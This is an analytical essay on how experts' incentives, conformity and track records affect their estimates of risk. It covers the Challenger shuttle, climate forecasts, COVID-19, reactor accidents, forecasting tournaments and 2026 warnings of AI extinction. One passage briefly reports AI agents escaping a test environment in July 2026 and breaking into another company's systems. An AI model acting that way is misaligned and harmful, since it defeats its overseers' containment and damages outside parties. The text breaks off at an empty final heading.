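Experts who understand a question well can still give an estimate that suits their employer, funders or friends. Nearly everyone who knows enough about a hazard to estimate it also earns a living from it, so a motive is easy to find and proves little. To find out whether the motive changed the estimate, one can compare estimates from people who know the same facts but have different interests, or check whether an expert's methods keep changing in ways that suit their interests.

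### Pressures in both directions

Researchers who study a danger may get more grants if the public fears it, while an organisation that runs a hazardous machine has reason to call it safe. Reporters prefer to quote dramatic statements, but an expert's employer may not welcome them. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that AI companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, September 2026). A nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety collected these statements, so contented employees are probably missing from them.

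Blame for mistakes is often unequal too. Suppose a false alarm would cost an expert an amount *F* in reputation, and silence before a real disaster would cost *M*. If the expert gives the disaster a probability *p*, a warning costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and silence costs *pM*. Someone who cared only about reputation would warn when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If both mistakes would hurt an expert's reputation equally, the threshold is 50%. If a false alarm would hurt it four times as much as a missed disaster, the threshold rises to 80%. If a missed disaster would hurt it nine times as much as a false alarm, as it might for an official in charge of flood warnings, the threshold falls to 10%. Human extinction would leave nobody to blame the expert, so *M* is zero, and an expert who cared only about reputation would never warn of it. But stating a probability is safer than making a flat prediction,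 because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can point out, if nothing happens, that they thought survival nine times as likely.

Experts who stray far from their colleagues' estimates risk ridicule, so opinions gather around whatever the group already believes, which may be cautious in one field and alarming in another. A field can also become one-sided because of who joins it. People who fear AI have more reason to take jobs in AI safety, and people who don't fear it have fewer qualms about building it. The agreement within each group can then look like a consensus of informed people, although many members held that opinion before they joined.

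### The *Challenger* estimates

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from NASA's management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

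*Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and 0.025% if it is 1 in 100,000. The accident therefore favoured the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 by a factor of almost 900.

The engineers did not all agree, however. Feynman recorded four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail on a mission:

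| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record. In about 250,000 seconds of running, the engines had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, but only three times in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission takes about 500 seconds, so the risk was 1 in 500 per engine, not counting the known problems NASA hadn't solved.

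Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engines as well as anyone, yet their estimate of the risk was about a thirtieth of the Marshall engineers'. Trusting the people closest to the hardware would have failed here. The order of the estimates fits the experts' interests, since the outsider gave the highest and the manufacturer and NASA's managers gave the lowest. But Feynman left open whether the managers were trying to reassure the government so that NASA would keep its funding, or sincerely believed their number because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. Much of his information on the engines also came from interviews after the accident, when hindsight may have made some engineers gloomier.

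Stronger evidence that pressure distorted NASA's judgment comes from its rules for the engines' turbine blades. The American aviation authority's practice was to let a part serve for half the time that two samples had run without failing, and to count a crack as a failure. NASA found cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, then set the limit for all such blades at 1,375 seconds. Officials defended this by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, but two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, NASA changed its rules to count only blades that broke completely as failures.

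Each of these changes made it easier to keep flying. Without pressure, honest mistakes would have tightened the rules about as often as they loosened them. Nobody had to lie for this to happen, and Feynman noted that the arguments for the changes often seemed logical.

### "Least drama" in climate science

Critics of climate scientists often accuse them of exaggerating to win attention and grants. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), argue that scientists instead tend to understate the danger, a bias they call "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, and so demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones.

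Part of their evidence compares old forecasts with what happened. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. From 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted. Temperature forecasts did better, with warming since 1990 in the upper part of the range projected in 2001. The IPCC's first report, however, overestimated both warming and the rate of sea-level rise.

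Brysse and colleagues also describe how critics punished a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman promised to wait for a complete story before issuing another press release. The researchers knew of no comparable case of environmentalists attacking scientists for being too undramatic. In the terms used above, *F* was large and *M* was small. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that for many climate scenarios the scientists' best guesses had been worse than the figures in the IPCC's reports.

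The IPCC's 2007 report shows how a group can arrive at a cautious number. The panel had seen parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than its models allowed, but had no reliable way to calculate what would follow. It left any future acceleration of the ice out of its projection, said so, and published a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists gave estimates as high as two metres. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the tendency towards least drama is stronger in groups that must agree on a text than in scientists working alone.

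The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, calls this evidence "weak tea". He thinks the examples show that scientists prefer what they can calculate to what they can only describe, not that they avoid drama. He also names researchers who made dramatic predictions on poor grounds, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, and says he and other critics objected to the lack of physics, not to the alarm. He adds that the theory is hard to refute, because reticent scientists would not admit to being reticent. A colleague replied below the post that dramatic predictions are the exception, and that scientists who make them risk ridicule and public attack.

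Schmidt is right that the motive remains unproven. The underestimates are real, but several of them concern the same rising sea and stem from the same poor understanding of ice sheets, so they may amount to one mistake counted more than once. Brysse and colleagues say that they examined only a small part of all climate projections and that other explanations are possible. Their most useful comparison is with the 1980s debate over whether a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, in which no industry or government had a stake. Some geologists resisted the idea partly because it seemed too sensational, which suggests that scientists can play down drama without outside pressure. Readers of expert reports can learn from this to look for what the experts left out because they couldn't calculate it.

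### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent about three years in all at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he didn't call it fake. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. In the same post, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, the figure CBS News reported. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

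Others soon gave similar numbers. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, called 10% "not unreasonable". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote of perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from going about their lives, through death, enslavement or events such as a major war. His estimate covers far more than extinction, so the figures are less alike than they look. They are also not independent, because Hinton was responding to a number already in the news and many of the people who warn of AI have worked together for years.

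Some critics suspect that AI insiders' warnings of catastrophe are a sales pitch. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Anthropic was weeks away from an initial public offering that could value it at $2 trillion. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour reads the warnings as a claim that the insiders' own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise thinks that tales of disaster win press coverage and impress investors. Serazio (2026) is more careful in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the danger may be real but argues that the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", because a technology that could end civilisation must be powerful enough for office work.

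Some financial analysts agree about the effect. One told Peck (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026) that if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. Another investor reported fears that the talk could backfire by prompting the White House to take a share of the company. So even people who study these companies for a living disagree about whether the warnings raise or lower the companies' value.

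The speakers replied that they had little to gain. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares, and that he said he no longer profited from a higher valuation. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, but he admitted that the company has no plan for its most dangerous product, and companies rarely advertise that way. The beliefs are also older than the share sale. Paul Christiano, who warned in September that "most people could die" if companies build superintelligence without better safeguards, had written an influential paper on AI safety with a future founder of Anthropic in 2016. Many AI researchers also gave similar figures in the 2023 survey, and few of them can have been hoping to raise Anthropic's share price.

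None of this answers Serazio's point about the effect of the warnings, because a sincere warning can still help sales. But that effect distorts an estimate of the danger only if it influenced the person who made the estimate.

People who call the risk negligible have interests of their own. Jensen Huang said that those who warn must have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). He heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies depend on and would presumably lose sales if AI development slowed. He also prefers existing laws to new regulation of AI (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). His "0% chance" referred to the world ending by 2030, so it doesn't strictly contradict Hubinger's figure, which covers a decade. Yann LeCun, who told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero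 concerns' about human extinction*), runs a new AI company.

LeCun's explanation of the warnings conflicts with the theory that they are a sales tactic. He called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and blamed the effective altruism movement, whose members he considers paranoid. His explanation attributes the warnings to conformity and self-selection. Experts who gave up shares could still be subject to both, since people often give up money for mistaken beliefs. Williams, who is sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, describes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) a community that has "coalesced" around a set of views, but warns against dismissing its members as frauds, since well-informed people outside the companies take the same views seriously.

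Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior AI developers are generally more concerned. They may know more about what is coming, but they may also own more shares or have entered the field early because they were already worried. To separate these explanations, someone would have to record people's estimates before they join a company and again as their knowledge and shareholdings grow.

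Experts can behave calmly and still sincerely believe in the danger they describe. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, accepts that safety researchers mean what they say, but finds it strange that people who expect a possible apocalypse write measured posts about it and work for AI companies. Many of these researchers believe that a less careful competitor would take over if their company stopped, so they can sincerely fear AI and still work there.

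### How much a motive should count

The likelihood ratio shows how a motive changes a statement's value as evidence. The table uses invented figures for three equally knowledgeable experts and assumes, as before, that each one either warns or reassures.

| The expert | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Ratio of a warning | 1% becomes | Ratio of a reassurance | 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
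| Gains by warning | 90% | 45% | 2 | 2.0% | 0.18 | 0.18% |
| Has nothing at stake | 60% | 10% | 6 | 5.7% | 0.44 | 0.45% |
| Loses by warning | 30% | 2% | 15 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.72% |

Someone who stands to lose by warning of a danger would rarely raise a false alarm, so their warning is strong evidence. Their reassurance is weak evidence because they would probably have given it even if the danger were real. A warning from a chip seller should therefore raise our estimate of the danger a lot, while a reassurance should lower it only a little.

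An interested party's statement still carries some weight. If an expert who gains by warning is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't, their warning has a likelihood ratio of 2 and doubles the odds that the danger is real. The objection "They would say that, wouldn't they?" is a reason to move the ratio closer to 1. People who use it to dismiss a statement altogether are treating the ratio as exactly 1, which assumes the expert would be just as likely to say the same thing if there were no danger.

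Often we don't know whether an expert gains or loses by warning. For example, it's unclear whether extinction warnings raise or lower Anthropic's value. Suppose an expert is equally likely to gain or to lose. They will then warn 60% of the time if the danger is real and 23.5% of the time if it isn't, a ratio of about 2.6. This is much closer to the ratio of 2 for experts who gain by warning than to the 15 for those who lose, because most false alarms would come from experts who gain by them. A statement should get the full weight of a statement against interest only when the loss is clear. Coxon's lost shares are fairly clear evidence of a financial sacrifice, but his posts also reached more than 100 million people within days, and some people value that more than money.

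When experts stand to lose by making a statement, their making it is better evidence that they are sincere than that they are right. In the table, the expert who loses by warning has the highest ratio because the loss deters them unless their evidence is strong. If their conviction comes from their friends instead, the loss still deters the half-hearted, but people who are convinced and mistaken will warn anyway. Coxon's resignation therefore weakens the claim that he was marketing AI much more than it weakens LeCun's claim that a whole community has talked itself into fear.

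### What the usual remedies can do

Disclosure shows readers which interests exist, but not how to correct for them. Brysse and colleagues disclosed that part of their funding came from a research programme of the oil company BP and Princeton University. A reader who expects oil funding to produce reassuring findings would find their conclusion more credible because of this, while one who thinks climate researchers benefit from alarm would find it less credible. Companies selling shares also have legal reasons to list every serious risk they can think of, so Anthropic's plan to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is weak evidence of how likely the company considers those risks.

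A panel with members from opposing sides produces a neutral estimate only if their biases happen to be equal. The ordinary average of the shuttle estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 200, while averaging their logarithms gives about 1 in 3,200, and neither calculation uses any knowledge of rockets. Opposing sides are more useful for finding each other's mistakes. The part of the shuttle programme that most impressed Feynman was its flight software, which a separate group tested as a suspicious customer would. The group had found only about six errors in these tests, and each led to a serious investigation of its cause. Managers had still suggested cutting back the tests as expensive and unnecessary, so a group like this needs a budget that the people it checks don't control.

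Members of a mixed panel may start to conform again if they have to agree on a single text. They will tend to drop whatever their colleagues find embarrassing, as Brysse and colleagues suspect happened with the ice sheets. Publishing each member's own estimate beside the joint one would let readers see any differences that the joint text left out.

Answering anonymously protects experts from their employers and brings them no publicity, so it helps most when they privately believe something they dare not say. It doesn't correct for beliefs that a group has already instilled, or for who entered the field. It also prevents readers from seeing who spoke against their own interest. An anonymous estimate of 10% from Nvidia's management would look the same as one from an AI safety charity. Organisers can restore some of this information by publishing each respondent's type of employer and whether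 they hold shares, provided the groups are large enough to hide individuals.

Asking experts for their reasons is more useful, at least where outsiders can check them. The range safety officer, who was responsible for protecting the public during launches, based his estimate for solid-fuel rockets on nearly 2,900 earlier flights, of which 121 had failed. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Even a non-engineer can see that the officer was relying on flight records, while the officials were expressing a hope. But clever people can also produce reasons for a convenient conclusion, as they did in the arguments over the turbine blades.

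The AI dispute has fewer records to check, but experts' reasons still help. In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. LeCun said he wasn't concerned because the agents had done what they were asked and their enclosures were badly designed. Security specialists can examine that claim whatever they think of his company. Even if he is right about that incident, it doesn't follow that much more capable systems pose zero risk. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" needs the same scrutiny. His colleagues can confirm or dispute his remark that nobody at Anthropic yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence, but the remark doesn't explain why he chose 10% instead of 1% or 50%.

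## How reliable have experts been where they could be checked?

The best-known test of expert forecasts comes from politics. From the mid-1980s to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same, and the experts gave each answer a probability. Tetlock asked them questions both inside and outside their own fields.

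*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock's book on the study, reports that the experts did little better than someone who gave all three answers the same probability. They were more accurate than undergraduates who had read short briefings, but less accurate than simple rules such as "recent trends will continue". Specialists were no better in their own field than well-read people from other fields. Tetlock and colleagues found that the most overconfident experts tended to give more interviews and advise governments more often, so the forecasts that reach the public may be worse than average.

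These results don't necessarily apply to engineering or medicine. Political experts rarely see the same situation twice, and they may wait years to learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day, and their probabilities match the outcomes well. Tetlock also avoided questions that experts would have found too easy, which made it harder for them to do better than guessing. Overconfidence is common in other fields, though the degree varies. Lin and Bier examined about 5,000 ranges from 27 studies. The professionals who gave them, mostly working in their own fields, had expected the ranges to contain the true value 90% of the time. In every study, fewer than 90% of the ranges contained it.

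### Pandemics

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public to predict the course of COVID-19 up to the end of that year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021). Participants each gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Median expert | Median layperson | Outcome | Experts whose range contained it |
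|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% |
| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 42% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% |

The experts' estimates were closer than the public's on every question, but the experts were far too confident. Well-judged ranges would have contained three of the four outcomes on average, while the experts' ranges contained 1.8 and the public's 0.5. For members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test, the average was 0.7.

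The study tested quick guesses by people recruited through social media, and only 19 of the 140 were epidemiologists. The four outcomes are also not fully independent, because the researchers calculated the number of infections from the death count and an estimated fatality rate.

Specialists in infectious disease have also made large forecasting errors. In mid-March 2020, 18 American experts in modelling infectious diseases forecast the number of reported cases on 29 March. The top of their combined 80% range was 81,500, but the actual number was 139,061. The same group's range for American deaths by the end of the year, 195,000 to 1.2 million, did include the official count of 379,705. Forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak tended to be too high instead. Only 37% of published predictions fell between half and one and a half times the actual number of deaths, and four of seven "best case"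 predictions were still too high. Because epidemic forecasts have erred in both directions, always adjusting them upward or always downward would not correct them.

Mathematical models do not always predict better than people. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes three earlier comparisons in which people generally predicted case numbers better than the models did. But in the two that covered COVID-19, combined forecasts from models predicted deaths better than combined forecasts from people.

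### Reactor accidents

Engineers can sometimes calculate the risk of an accident that has never happened by listing the failures that would have to occur together and multiplying their probabilities. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, usually called WASH-1400, did this for American nuclear power plants. It estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

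The American record no longer counts for much against the expert estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The estimate looked badly wrong in March 1979, when part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had run for only about 500 reactor-years by then, and if the estimate was right, the chance of a melt that soon was about 2.5%. They have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years without a second such accident, and the estimate implies a 22% chance of at least one over that period.

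The worldwide record is a little worse. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years, cores melted in major accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At WASH-1400's rate, the expected number is one, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. Chernobyl's reactor was very different in design from the two American reactors the study analysed. At Fukushima, a tsunami disabled several reactors' backup systems at once, and that kind of shared cause is easy to miss when multiplying separate probabilities.

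An estimate that is too low by a factor of about three is still far more accurate than the 1 in 100,000 that NASA's managers gave for the shuttle. The study's margins of error were less reliable. In 1978, reviewers working for the American nuclear regulator concluded that these margins were much too narrow, though they couldn't say whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low.

Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* gives the study's range for an accident like Three Mile Island as 1 in 250 to 1 in 25,000 reactor-years. At 1 in 250, the United States should have had about 20 such accidents by now. But a warning can look exaggerated after it leads people to fix the danger. The industry changed its training and equipment after the accident, so the shortfall doesn't prove that 1 in 250 was too high in 1975.

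### False alarms and missed dangers

The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected cases in which someone had warned of a real hazard and the authorities had done nothing. Its editors invited industry to send examples of authorities acting on false alarms, but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner searched for false alarms themselves and found 88 alleged cases.

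They accepted a case only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not real. Four cases passed:

- In 1976 the American government began to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 it required labels on the sweetener saccharin, which it wrongly believed to cause cancer in humans.
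- American regulators were reluctant to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs.
- In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precautions.

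The figure of four out of 88 can't be used to estimate how often warnings are wrong, because the cases came mostly from a few books and articles by critics of regulation, and nobody knows how many other warnings were made over the same years. The conditions for a false alarm also exclude some plain mistakes. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner don't count this as a false alarm, because no regulator restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but someone deciding whether to believe a warning should count it.

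Critics of precaution use a looser test and count any scare they judge unfounded as a false alarm. Their wider complaint, as Cambridge Network summarised it when the 2013 volume came out, is that precaution is a blunt instrument that kills off new technologies. Counting false alarms can't settle whether they're right, because a rule against a real risk can also do more harm than it prevents.

The swine flu case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a warning was mistaken. A new strain had infected twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and every new strain known until then had caused a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million and vaccinated 40 million people, some of whom died as a result. No epidemic followed, so the experts were wrong if they had thought one was certain. But if they had put the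 chance at 10%, this was the outcome they should have expected, and it is little evidence about their judgement.

### The tournament's first results

Numerical forecasts avoid this problem if there are enough of them. The 2022 tournament on existential risk included 172 questions, many about smaller, nearer-term events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 to be settled, on subjects such as AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

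Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate in the tournament. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But the typical superforecaster or expert, like Tetlock's political experts, failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or continuing the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than its members' individual forecasts, though it didn't clearly beat the trend rule either.

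Both groups expected much less progress in AI than there was. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many school and university subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
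| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because faster progress in language models raises all four scores, so their combined weight as evidence is probably closer to that of a single question. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

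The experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off. The experts expected this hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Better knowledge of technology therefore doesn't fully explain the experts' lead on AI. A general tendency to expect rapid technical change would explain both that lead and their larger errors on hydrogen.

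The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero. The institute had earlier found that participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, but that skill hasn't yet been shown to go with knowledge of the dangers.

### What the newer AI forecasts got wrong

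Unlike forecasters in 2022, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had seen ChatGPT when they began answering monthly questions in 2025, but they still underestimated AI progress. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published the panel's first forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a panel member, compared several of the panel's predictions with what happened.

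| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd chose which questions to discuss, so this is not a complete score. Still, some forecasts seem to have greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The median expert on the panel had given a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, the panel was right to consider this more likely than not, but Alexander (2026), in *The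 AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that only a few months earlier top forecasters had given it a 5% chance of happening that year. Todd also reports that the median researcher in the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey had expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve such a problem.

A forecaster isn't discredited if one event they gave a 5% chance happens, but a run of such surprises in the same direction suggests a shared error. Todd attributes his own early misses partly to assuming that a recent speed-up might fade.

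In other comparisons, forecasters did better or erred in the opposite direction. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their overall pace "just right". Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now, and Todd agrees they were right. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superhuman, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

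Test scores may also exaggerate what AI does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success. Those extrapolated from a well-known benchmark were 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI reported for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Experts who expected modest scores and modest effects were therefore wrong about the scores but closer on the effects. Neither result is much evidence about whether very capable AI would be dangerous, which is what the superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament mostly disagreed about.

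Some forecasters have begun to revise their views on AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the spring of 2026 with those from nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale of AI's importance by 2040, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI progress by more in the tournament, made the larger change. They now expect some milestones earlier than the experts do, including AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours (2028 versus 2030).

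That adjustment may still be too small. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest such task was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey's definition requires an affordable system that outperforms about 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

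### From months to decades

All these results concern events at most a few years away. To learn whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over eighty, we would have to score the same people's forecasts over both periods, which would take eighty years. The tournament's organisers plan to compare accuracy on questions that end in 2024, 2030 and 2050. One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

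One reason to doubt that short-run forecasting skill carries over to catastrophic risks is that a forecaster who always expects little to change will score well in most years. Predicting no change did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe means estimating the chance of drastic change, and a good score over two quiet years can't show that someone does this well.

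Forecasting skill may not carry over from one subject to another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) revisits a well-regarded set of AI predictions and finds that the technical ones mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Existential risk from AI depends on both technical developments and political and cultural ones. Even large samples can hide such differences in accuracy. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

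### How many questions separate 1% from 0.1%?

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of many unrelated disasters, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. Whenever a disaster fails to happen, the second forecaster gains a little credit, because they gave that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the first gave it 99%. The likelihood ratio is

0.999 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.009

After *n* questions without a disaster, the ratio in favour of the second forecaster is 1.009ⁿ. For the 38 settled questions in the tournament, it would be about 1.4, which is very weak evidence. It takes 331 questions to reach 20 to 1, and 509 to reach 100 to 1. A single disaster favours the first forecaster by 10 to 1, which cancels the evidence from about 254 questions without one.

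A fair test needs even more questions, because disasters may well occur during it. If we want at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong forecaster, whichever of them is right, we need at least about 630 questions, and we side with the 1% forecaster if three or more disasters happen. If we could settle ten questions a year, the test would take 63 years. The questions would also have to be independent, but most disasters that could kill a large share of humanity have some causes in common, such as a war between great powers.

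This assumes that each forecaster gives every question the same probability. A forecaster who can tell the more likely disasters from the less likely ones would show their skill sooner. Even so, a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about whether the annual risk was one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

### Forecasts that nobody could live to score

Unlike a flood forecaster, someone who forecasts human extinction can't be shown to have been too optimistic, because nobody would be left to score the forecast. If anyone is left to score the forecasts, whoever gave extinction the lowest probability will score best, even if humanity survived by luck. The physicists faced this problem when they used the Earth's survival as evidence that colliders were safe.

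Our survival so far may be weak evidence that the risk has been low. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, half with a 1% chance of extinction each year and half with a 0.01% chance. After a century, about 183 of the dangerous planets and 495 of the safe ones still have inhabitants. Someone picked at random from the surviving planets has a 73% chance of living on a safe one, up from 50% at the start. On this reasoning, a century of survival favors safety by a likelihood ratio of only 2.7.

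The opposite argument is that the inhabitants of any surviving planet, dangerous or safe, will find no extinctions in their past. Since they could not have found anything else, this record is not evidence of how safe their planet is, and the ratio is 1. The philosopher John Leslie answered arguments of this kind with the story of a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed their own death, but would be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

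Philosophers still disagree about this. Leslie's prisoner knew about the firing squad and could expect to die, but nobody existed beforehand to wonder whether humanity would appear. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that any history written by survivors leaves out the worst disasters, so disaster rates estimated from it are too low. The safest evidence comes from disasters and near misses that would have left witnesses however they turned out. The tournament has a few questions about such events. For example, experts and superforecasters both expect about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, and people will be able to count them.

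### AI forecasters

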